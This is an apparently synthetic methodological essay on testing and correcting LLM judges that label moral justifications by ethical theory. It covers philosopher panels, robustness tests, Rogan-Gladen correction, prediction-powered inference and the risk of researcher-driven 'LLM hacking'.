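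Zhu and Lazar then looked for points that only the philosophers or only the models had made, using 100 dilemmas where the philosophers seemed to have the most points of their own. GPT-5.4 mini labelled each point by the kind of consideration it raised. The five main labels are below, with each count as a share of all the points unique to that side:

| Main label | Only in philosophers' criteria | Only in models' criteria |
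|---|---|---|
| Consequences, harm or benefit | 917 (36%) | 878 (15%) |
| Practical wisdom or framing | 542 (21%) | 2,559 (45%) |
| Epistemic humility | 285 (11%) | 829 (14%) |
| Duties, rights or autonomy | 237 (9%) | 397 (7%) |
| Role obligations or boundaries | 176 (7%) | 173 (3%) |

The models raised more points about duties and rights than the philosophers did, but those points made up a smaller share of the models' total. The two groups raised similar numbers of points about consequences, but these made up more than twice as large a share of the philosophers' total as of the models'. The counts combine comparisons with 11 models, so the same criterion from a philosopher can be counted up to 11 times.

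More importantly for coding, GPT-5.4 mini, not a philosopher, assigned these labels. Its prompt included whether a person or a model had written each criterion, so the labels may partly reflect assumptions about how people and models reason. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that the labels may reflect the model's biases and print examples for readers to judge, but they report no comparison with human labels. The study therefore provides no evidence about whether GPT-5.4 mini labels moral considerations as a philosopher would.

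Zhu and Lazar also found that the philosophers often hadn't followed their instructions, which called for criteria that most good answers would meet. GPT-5.4 judged many of the criteria too specific and rewrote them. After a second model reviewed the rewrites, 44% of the criteria changed, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. For example, one criterion originally required the answer to describe the bad precedent you would set by making a habit of ignoring your therapist's advice. The new version requires the answer to address the significance of the therapist's recommendation.

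The new criterion is fairer to a good answer that never mentions precedent, but it would be worse for coding because it no longer contains the reason. An appeal to what happens when someone makes a habit of something can help a coder tell one kind of moral thinking from another, whereas a therapist's recommendation could matter to anyone, whatever kind of moral thinking they use. The philosophers' attention to particular lines of argument made some of their criteria poor for grading, but coders need to pay attention to such arguments.

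### Whether philosophers' own analyses stand out

There might seem to be little point in consulting philosophers if they were no better than other people at moral reasoning. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy et al., 2025) compared moral analyses by six models, ordinary people and professional philosophers. The models, from 2024 and 2025, included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All three groups responded to 12 new stories in which the researchers had mixed morally relevant facts with irrelevant details.

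Twelve philosophers each responded to three of the stories. For each story, the researchers chose the best answer from a philosopher and the best from a layperson. Nine of the 12 philosophers had an answer chosen. Then 586 members of the public compared answers in pairs. They judged, for example, who had better identified the morally relevant features and who had better combined their reasons into a conclusion.

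The philosophers did not do significantly better than the lay writers on any of the five questions. Three of the models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did worse than the lay writers at identifying relevant features, and none did better. In an earlier experiment, which used published stories and didn't include philosophers, four of the six models beat lay writers on the same question.

This is weaker evidence against philosophers than it appears. The researchers selected lay answers partly for their extensive and persuasive justifications, so a typical lay answer may be worse. Members of the public may also not give credit for a distinction they don't recognise. Finally, the experiment tested how well people write moral analyses. That is a different skill from identifying the theory behind someone else's, because a person can reason sensibly about a lost wallet without knowing how Kant's theory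 differs from Scanlon's.

Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, later claimed that models beat humans, including philosophers, at identifying the morally relevant features of a written case. The 2025 results don't support this. In the experiment that included philosophers, no model outperformed even the lay writers. Lazar describes a newer test with 1,000 cases, in which distracting details hardly changed which features the models picked out. But that test compares each model's answers with and without the distractions, so it cannot show how models compare with philosophers.

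### How philosophers can go wrong

In 2012 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman reported an experiment in which professional philosophers and other people judged moral dilemmas in different orders. The order affected the philosophers about as much as it affected the others. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, though they would have known most of these principles well.

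Order effects could also occur when philosophers code texts. After reading ten justifications about rights, a philosopher may be quicker to see deontology in an ambiguous eleventh. However, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested philosophers' own moral judgments, and order may affect people less when they classify other people's reasons. Order effects are also fairly easy to manage. If each philosopher reads the texts in a different random order, the effects should not push all the labels for a text in the same direction.

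A preference for one's own theory would be harder to remove. A rule utilitarian may read the promise sentence as rule utilitarian, while a Kantian may read it as Kantian. If a panel has three Kantians and two rule utilitarians, and each labels ambiguous texts with their own theory, the majority label for those texts will always be Kantian. Replacing one Kantian with a rule utilitarian would reverse those labels. Researchers could detect this preference by asking the philosophers which theory they hold and checking whether their labels tend to match it.

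Philosophers may also have learned the same distinctions from the same teachers. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), two of the three annotators had taken the same undergraduate program at a law school. Their training suits them to the work, but because they share it, their agreement is weaker evidence that their labels are correct.

Training can also lead a coder to read theory into ordinary language. A philosopher who reads "he was just using her" may think of Kant's rule against treating people merely as means. Most people who write that sentence mean only that he took advantage of her, which nearly every moral theory condemns.

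*The Moralization Corpus* (2025) shows how much annotators' experience can affect their labels. Five people and a set of models followed the same instructions to decide whether passages were moralizing. Two student assistants with a few months' experience labeled 23% and 24% of the passages as moralizing, while three experienced researchers averaged 38%. The researchers agreed with one another more than the students did, and the students' labels were closer to the models'.

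The students and models may have missed many real cases, or the researchers may have learned to see moralizing where other readers would not. The researchers' agreement doesn't show which explanation is right, because they had all worked on the same project. They were experts in that coding task, and the study doesn't describe them as philosophers. But comparing philosophers with models could easily produce the same pattern, which would be just as hard to interpret.

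### What philosophers know

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar object more generally to answer keys in ethics. Of the 69 studies they surveyed, 52 scored models' moral judgments against a reference standard. They argue that for most moral problems, except extreme ones, no such standard can capture the truth, because reasonable people disagree about the answer.

This objection is much stronger against an answer key for moral verdicts than against one for theory labels. Philosophers who disagree about whether lying is ever right can still agree that "lying is wrong no matter what good comes of it" is incompatible with act utilitarianism. They only need to know what the theory claims, not whether it is true. Snoswell and colleagues themselves recommend dividing moral justification into steps and comparing models with human experts at each one.

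The best argument for using philosophers is that theory labels are technical terms and philosophers know what they mean. A coder who thinks contractualism is about empathy has the wrong definition rather than a reasonable alternative opinion.

This knowledge may be most useful for recognizing deontological reasoning. *Small-scale utilitarianism* tested trolley dilemmas among farmers in Nicaragua, and one of the researchers and a graduate student coded comments that people had made while answering. Their kappa was 0.75 for utilitarian comments, such as "It's better for one to die than five," but only 0.41 for deontological ones, such as "This man also has a right to live." Utilitarian reasons in trolley dilemmas nearly all mention the number of lives, whereas deontological reasons may concern rights, duties, prohibitions or respect, and a philosopher knows what these have in common. The study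 included neither philosophers nor models, so it doesn't show whether a panel of philosophers would have agreed more often.

Philosophers can also say when a text doesn't show which theory its reasoning belongs to, as one of the ethicists did about Wikipedia. This judgment requires knowing how several theories would explain the same reason, so it may be the hardest for an untrained coder to make. A researcher who forces philosophers to choose a theory for every text loses much of the benefit of hiring them.

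However, philosophers' expertise is in ethical theories. They can explain what makes a duty Kantian, but they have no special knowledge of what a nurse meant by "It's my duty." The nurse's colleagues may understand that better, and the nurse herself certainly would. For a code like "appeals to a duty", careful readers who know how nurses talk may be as good as philosophers or better. The case for using philosophers is strongest for narrow labels such as "rule utilitarian" and "contractualist", but short texts least often support those labels.

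### When the philosophers disagree

Even a well-chosen panel will disagree about some texts, and the researcher has to combine several labels into one reference standard. Suppose one philosopher labels the promise sentence Kantian, another labels it rule utilitarian, and a third labels it contractualist.

The researcher could pick one philosopher at random, as *MoReBench* did with its two experts. A judge model that gave any of the three labels would then have a one-in-three chance of being right, however well it interpreted the sentence. The same problem limits scores on easier tasks. If the two *MoReBench* experts each said yes half the time, a kappa of 0.75 would mean they disagreed on 12.5% of decisions. On those decisions, a judge could match a randomly chosen expert only half the time on average, so its highest expected agreement overall would be about 94%.

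A majority vote gives no answer for this sentence, and in a larger panel the answer could depend on how many Kantians the researcher invited. Discussion might produce a single label, but the philosophers could reach it by deferring to the most senior among them.

For theory labels, it seems better to ask each philosopher which labels are defensible and accept every label they name. A judge that calls the promise sentence Kantian or contractualist would then be right, and one that calls it care ethics would probably be wrong. "No single theory" should be an available answer. But a generous panel could accept almost any label, which would make a high score meaningless. Researchers would need to report how many labels the panel accepted per text and how often a judge would be right by choosing at random.

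No published study seems to have used any of these standards to compare philosophers with models on justifications written by ordinary people. Huang and colleagues used assistants with some training in ethics, but those assistants scored reasoning that models had written. Samway and colleagues had machine learning students check their labels, and those students also read only models' answers. So nobody yet knows whether a current judge model's labels for ordinary people's justifications would differ from a philosopher's more than two philosophers' labels differ from each other.

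## How to test a coder and correct its results

A researcher with 10,000 justifications to code can't wait for somebody else to make that comparison, but she can test a judge model herself. It makes sense to start with the tests that take the least work, because a model that fails those isn't worth testing further.

| Test | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Label texts whose authors state their theory | The coder misses a theory even when the reasoning makes it plain |
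| Label texts that give the same reason in different words, or different reasons in similar words | The labels follow vocabulary |
| Repeat the coding and reword the prompt | The labels depend on chance or on the phrasing of the instructions |
| Ask the writers follow-up questions | The coder misread the reason, or the writer doesn't hold the theory |
| Predict the writers' judgments in new cases | The labels carry no information about how the writers judge |

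### Authors who state their theory

When a philosopher says she is a rule utilitarian and then defends a verdict, her stated theory can serve as the label for her text, so no coder has to assign one. The researcher can delete the names of theories from the text and check whether the judge model still classifies it as rule utilitarian.

Models have probably read the published philosophy that would be the obvious source of test passages. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, a team led from the University of Connecticut, found signs of this while testing a related skill in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (July 2026). Qwen3.7-Max extracted arguments from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's articles on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, and an expert review removed about a third of them. Twelve models then read a passage with either an argument's premises or its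 conclusion, and had to supply the other.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, judged whether the models' answers matched the key. The models' F1 scores were low, ranging from 0.39 to 0.51. Some of the lost points may be due to the judge's mistakes, since its agreement with a human rater had a kappa of only about 0.52.

The format of the answers also lowered scores. Models often listed three to six conclusions where the answer key had one. They also split "deception and breaking promises are wrong" into two correct statements, and the judge gave no credit for either. Kierans and colleagues read the reasoning traces of Claude Opus 4.5 and found no sign that it was refusing to engage with the arguments. In follow-up tests with five models, telling Claude Opus 4.5 how many premises to supply raised its score on questions that asked for premises from 0.51 to 0.66. When all the models got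 the same improved instructions, the average over all questions rose from 0.51 to 0.58. GPT-5.1 still led by about 0.09, so format explains much but not all of the original result.

The researchers also removed the passage and left only the premises. Scores hardly fell, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose by 0.13 to 0.27. The models had apparently learned these arguments in training. If a judge model correctly labels a famous passage as Kantian, the label may likewise come from training data that identifies the author. New texts avoid this problem, so a researcher could ask philosophers to each write two sentences about an invented case, reasoning from the theory they hold.

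The source of a text is not a safe label for its ethical theory. One argument in the evaluation shows why, although the evaluation didn't ask any model for a theory label. It comes from the article on consequentialism and concludes that deception and breaking promises are wrong even when they cause no pain. Most coders who saw only that conclusion would choose deontology, but the argument belongs to a form of consequentialism because it relies on the premise that false belief is bad in itself. Encyclopedia articles also describe objections to the theories they cover, so a passage in the article on virtue ethics may be an argument against virtue ethics.

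### Same reason, different words

A judge model could pass the first test by recognising a theory's usual vocabulary. To find out, the researcher writes sets of four short texts, such as these:

| Reason | In the language of duty | In the language of results |
|---|---|---|
| A promise | "I have a duty to drive her home, because I said I would." | "There's more to gain from staying in, but I said I'd drive her home." |
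| A harm | "I have a duty to drive her home, because she'd freeze waiting for the bus." | "The result is better if I drive her home, because she'd freeze waiting for the bus." |

If the codes are "appeals to a promise" and "appeals to a harm", the label should change between the rows and stay the same within each row. A model that reacts to moral words, as several did with "must" and "ought to", will do the opposite. With 50 such sets, the researcher can report how often changing the words alters the label, which should be close to 0%, and how often changing the reason does, which should be close to 100%.

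Another set of pairs can keep the reason the same and reverse the verdict: "She should have gone, because she'd promised to come" and "She shouldn't have gone, because she'd promised to stay." A coder that labels these differently is coding the verdict instead of the reason.

Rewriting a text can accidentally change the reason it gives. "I have a duty to go" arguably claims more than "I'm going." Several people should therefore check the texts first. This is harder than it sounds, since the two reviewers in the Reddit study flagged almost entirely different rewrites.

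### Repeated runs, new prompts and unseen texts

Repeating the coding costs almost nothing and shows how consistent a model is. Hudde and Taflinger got the same code for more than 99% of the survey answers when they reran a model with the temperature at zero. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, doesn't allow that setting, and any two of its three runs agreed on 92% to 94% of answers. Disagreement on 6% to 8% of answers may not matter for a common label, but for a theory that appears in only 5% of texts, it could change most of the list of texts given that label.

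Rewording the prompt can have a larger effect. Bunt and colleagues first asked GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, to find "other-initiations of repair", the technical term for moments when someone in a conversation asks what the other person meant. When they changed the term to "clarification requests", the F1 score rose from 0.61 to 0.77. A judge model may similarly do better if the prompt says "several basic duties that can conflict" instead of "Rossian pluralism".

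If a researcher tries many prompts and keeps the best one, that prompt may suit only the texts she tried it on. Bunt and colleagues therefore set aside 1,000 texts per task for a final test. The table shows the results for the best prompt on the first task and the shortest prompt on the other two. The middle column gives the human coders' reliability, measured by Krippendorff's alpha for the first two tasks and, for the third, by an intraclass correlation, a similar measure for numerical ratings.

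| Task | Human coders with each other | GPT-4o on unseen texts |
|---|---|---|
| Reported speech in diaries | 0.66 | Precision 0.85, recall 0.77 |
| Clarification requests online | 0.81 | Precision 0.72, recall 0.84 |
| Severity of harm in hospital complaints | 0.86 | Same rating for 34% of texts, weighted kappa 0.57 |

The overall F1 score for each of the first two tasks was 0.91, but it includes the many texts that contained nothing to find. GPT-4o missed reported speech in 23% of the diary entries that contained it.

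GPT-4o did worst on harm, where the human coders were most reliable. It tended to rate how ill the patient was instead of the harm that staff had caused. A judge model could make the same mistake with a justification by labelling the situation instead of the writer's reason. A coder can see reported speech in the text but has to infer harm from the story. Theory labels are more like harm in this respect, so the good results on the first two tasks are weak evidence of how well a model would assign them.

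The newer models that Hudde and Taflinger tested did well on a task of medium difficulty. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, agreed with the researchers' own codes for the 1,419 answers about dating at a kappa of 0.72. The two master's students agreed with those codes at 0.65 and 0.66, and with each other at 0.60. The cheaper models GPT-5 nano and Mistral Small 4 did considerably worse than the students. Every model did worse on the 44% of answers where at least one student disagreed with the researchers' codes. Sentences about promises would probably fall into that harder group, so a researcher should report results separately for clear and ambiguous texts.

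Testing a model can also lead researchers to change their codebook. When GPT-4o counted "she promised" as reported speech, Bunt and colleagues decided it was right and changed their codebook to match. The change may well have improved the codebook, but they warn that researchers who keep adjusting their definitions to fit the model's output will end up with high but meaningless agreement.

### Asking the writers

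The people who wrote the 10,000 justifications can say what they meant, but none of the tests so far involves them. In this test, the researcher draws a random sample of writers from each label, and an interviewer who doesn't know the labels asks each writer why the reason they gave matters. If the justifications of 40 nurses were labeled "deontological" and 25 of those nurses say that the duty to report a drunk colleague exists only to protect patients, the label is wrong for most of the group, even if the coders agreed on it.

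Writers can still be mistaken about their reasons, so it is also worth testing whether the labels predict how the writers will judge a new case. Hudde and Taflinger could run a similar test because their survey included an experiment in which respondents rated fictional dating profiles, some of which named a political party. People whose written answers were coded "unwilling" lost much of their interest when a profile came from the other party, while people coded "willing" hardly reacted. The results were almost identical whether the researchers, the students or the models did the coding.

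This is good evidence that the codes measured something real, but it could not have exposed most coding errors. For the experiment, the researchers merged their 15 codes into four groups: willing, unwilling, "it depends" and other. A coder could have confused one reason for unwillingness with another every time without changing the result. Such errors matter more for theory labels, because a researcher who assigns them wants to measure the differences between reasons.

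A theory label can also appear to predict judgments when it only reflects the writer's first verdict. In an invented example, 100 people say that somebody should keep an inconvenient promise and 100 say that she should break it. The coder labels 80 of the first group deontological and 20 utilitarian, and labels 20 of the second group deontological and 80 utilitarian. In a new case, 75% of the first group and 25% of the second favour keeping the promise, whatever their label. As a result, 65% of the people labelled deontological favour keeping it, compared with 35% of those labelled utilitarian. This difference of 30 percentage points comes entirely from the first verdict, so the label adds nothing for a researcher who already knows that verdict. Researchers should therefore compare people who gave the same verdict for different reasons.

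### How errors change a percentage

A coder who passes these tests will still make mistakes, and mistakes don't cancel out just because there are many texts. *Sensitivity* is the share of texts with some feature that the coder labels correctly, and *specificity* is the share of texts without the feature that the coder correctly leaves unlabelled. If the sensitivity is 0.85, the specificity is 0.90 and 10% of the texts really are utilitarian, the coder will report:

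0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.085 + 0.090 = 17.5%

More than half of the texts labeled utilitarian would be mislabeled, because the coder wrongly applies the label to 10% of the 90% of texts that aren't utilitarian. The same coder would underestimate the share of texts with a common label, and its estimate would be right on average only if the true share were 40%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

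true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.175 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.075 / 0.75 = 10%.

Comparisons between groups are more fragile. Suppose that 20% of nurses and 20% of shop workers give deontological reasons, and that the coder's sensitivity is 0.85 for both. Nurses use the word "duty" more often, so the coder wrongly labels more of their texts, and its specificity is 0.85 for nurses and 0.95 for shop workers. The observed shares are:

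- Shop workers: 0.20 × 0.85 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 21%
- Nurses: 0.20 × 0.85 + 0.80 × 0.15 = 29%

A researcher would report a difference of eight percentage points that doesn't exist. If she corrected both figures with the average specificity of 0.90, she would get 14.7% and 25.3%, a difference of almost 11 points. She would get 20% for both groups only if she used each group's own specificity.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that sharing a correction between groups can reverse a real comparison. The formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1 (Youden's J), so a smaller J magnifies any mismatch between the groups. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, J was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. Applying the same correction to both groups made the less accurate model appear better, with high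 confidence. Fiedler advises researchers to report J for each group and not to share a correction between groups where J clearly differs.

The MoralLens comparison could have this problem because the human check covered only reasoning that models wrote before making a choice. If Gemini 2.5 Flash made different mistakes on the explanations the models wrote afterwards, those mistakes could account for some of the reported difference.

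### Combining model labels with human ones

The formula requires estimates of sensitivity and specificity, which come from texts that both people and the model have coded. Those estimates are uncertain, which can make the corrected result less precise than one based on the human labels alone. Suppose people code 200 randomly chosen texts, the model codes many thousands, and the other figures are as in the first example. The corrected share would be 10%, with a 95% margin of error of about 5.7 points. If the researcher ignored the model and counted only the 200 human labels, the margin would be about 4.2 points.

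*Prediction-powered inference* uses the same 200 texts better. It starts from the human labels and uses the model only to adjust for an unrepresentative sample:

estimate = human share in the sample + λ × (model's share in all texts − model's share in the sample)

Suppose people label 12% of the sample utilitarian, while the model labels 20% of the sample but only 17.5% of all the texts utilitarian. The sample therefore seems to contain too many texts that the model labels utilitarian, so the human figure is probably too high. With λ = 1, the estimate is 12% − 2.5% = 9.5%. In the refined version that Fiedler describes, the researcher chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. The best value here is about 0.47, which gives 10.8% and a margin of about 3.3 points. People would have to code about 310 texts to get that margin from human labels alone. Thousands of model labels therefore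 add about as much precision as 110 more human labels, which is useful but much less than one might expect from so many labels.

*Design-based supervised learning* extends the idea to regressions, such as a comparison of nurses with shop workers that takes their age into account. The researcher decides in advance how likely each text is to go to a human coder. She then replaces the label of every human-coded text with:

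model's label + (human label − model's label) / probability of human coding

If people code one text in 50, a utilitarian text that the model missed counts as 0 + 50 × (1 − 0) = 50, because it stands for about 50 similar mistakes among the texts nobody checked. A text that the model wrongly called utilitarian counts as 1 + 50 × (0 − 1) = −49. These values make no sense for single texts, but they average out to the right answer even if the model's errors differ between groups. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduced the method and reports low bias on 18 text classification tasks.

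Both methods require people to code a random sample of the texts. If the researcher gives them only the texts that look difficult and then treats those texts as typical, the correction will be wrong.

### Whether a model can replace a person

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) offers a way to test whether researchers can use a model in place of one of their human coders. For each human coder in turn, they check whether the model matches the remaining coders about as well as that person does. They set a margin in the model's favour because the model costs less than a human coder. If the model succeeds against at least half of the coders, they can justify using it.

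That test requires the same people to code every text. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each text, replaces one with the model's label, and checks how Krippendorff's alpha changes. By default, it allows disagreement to rise by up to a tenth. For example, if the human labels have an alpha of 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40. With the model's label included, disagreement may rise to 0.44, so alpha may fall to 0.56.

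Omar and colleagues applied the test to 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6, on 20 datasets. The models passed in 35% of cases with a standard prompt and in 47% when each used whichever prompt worked best, though choosing the prompt afterwards inflates the second figure. Results varied greatly by task. On a dataset of verdicts on real-life moral conflicts, the human alpha was 0.38. Replacing one person with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.45, and replacing one with the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B lowered it to 0.08. Gemini's result doesn't show that it could replace someone who codes theories, because the labels in this dataset were verdicts.

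The test seems to work when researchers can check it against known correct labels. On one set of images, it passed 8 of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 that were less accurate. However, the test measures agreement with the panel rather than correctness. If a panel has two students who think contractualism is about empathy and one philosopher who knows it isn't, a model that shares the students' mistake will raise the panel's agreement and is likely to pass.

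### "LLM hacking"

Even a model that passes can lead to a wrong conclusion, because a few errors in the wrong places can create or hide a difference between groups. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They repeated 37 social science coding tasks with 18 models, none newer than 2025, and tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model's labels and the human labels gave different results on whether there was a statistically significant difference, or on its direction.

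The risk of a wrong conclusion was about 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest, giving equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. GPT-4o, from 2024, found a difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show one, it missed the difference in 32% of cases and reversed it in 4%. Good coding didn't guarantee good conclusions, since one task had an F1 score of 0.93 but a risk of 50%. The risk was unrelated to how well the human coders agreed, which is consistent with GPT-4o's poor results on harm.

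These figures are not the odds that a published finding is wrong. Many of the errors occurred where the human result was close to the threshold for significance, so changing a few labels was enough to change the conclusion. In the dating study, where the effect was large, every coder led to the same conclusion. However, Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which the human coders disagreed, so their tasks were easier than coding sentences about promises would be.

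Baumann and colleagues showed what a dishonest researcher could do by choosing among the 18 models and a few wordings of each prompt. They could produce a false difference for 94% of the hypotheses that had none, hide 98% of the real differences and reverse 68%. An honest researcher who tries several prompts and keeps the one with the clearest result runs a similar risk of a wrong result without knowing it. The best protection is to choose the model, the prompt and the codebook before looking at the results, and to report every combination tried.

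Human labels helped more than better prompts did. With 100 human labels and no model, a difference appeared in about 10% of cases where none existed, compared with 30% to 40% when the researchers mixed human and model labels without a correction. Design-based supervised learning and a related method also reduced false differences, but they missed real ones far more often, by up to 60 percentage points. On average, 1,000 human labels alone did better than any method that used a model. These results are less favourable to correction than the calculation above, in which the model's labels narrowed the margin of error. That gain depends on a fairly accurate model and a good choice of λ, and neither is certain with few human labels.

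### Correcting towards the wrong standard

All of these corrections move the model's results towards what human coders would have said. Lee and colleagues state that they treat human judgments as the truth. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* warns that its method can be sensitive to errors in the human labels, and Omar and colleagues note that their test cannot detect mistakes the model shares with people.

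In the earlier example, coders label 80 of 100 justifications deontological, although 60 of those 80 say only that somebody made a promise, so the texts support a figure of 20%. If a codebook rule requires the label for those 60, and a judge model makes some mistakes and reports 70%, a correction based on the coders' labels will change the 70% to 80% and attach a narrow margin of error. The correction has worked as intended, but the result is further from 20%. Having philosophers code the sample would help only if they were free to reject the rule.

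The follow-up questions and the new cases can reveal this fault because their evidence comes from the writers, not from anyone who applied the codebook. If most of the 60 say they have no view about why promises matter, the researcher has to change the code to "appeals to a promise" and have people code the sample again before using those results to correct the model's.
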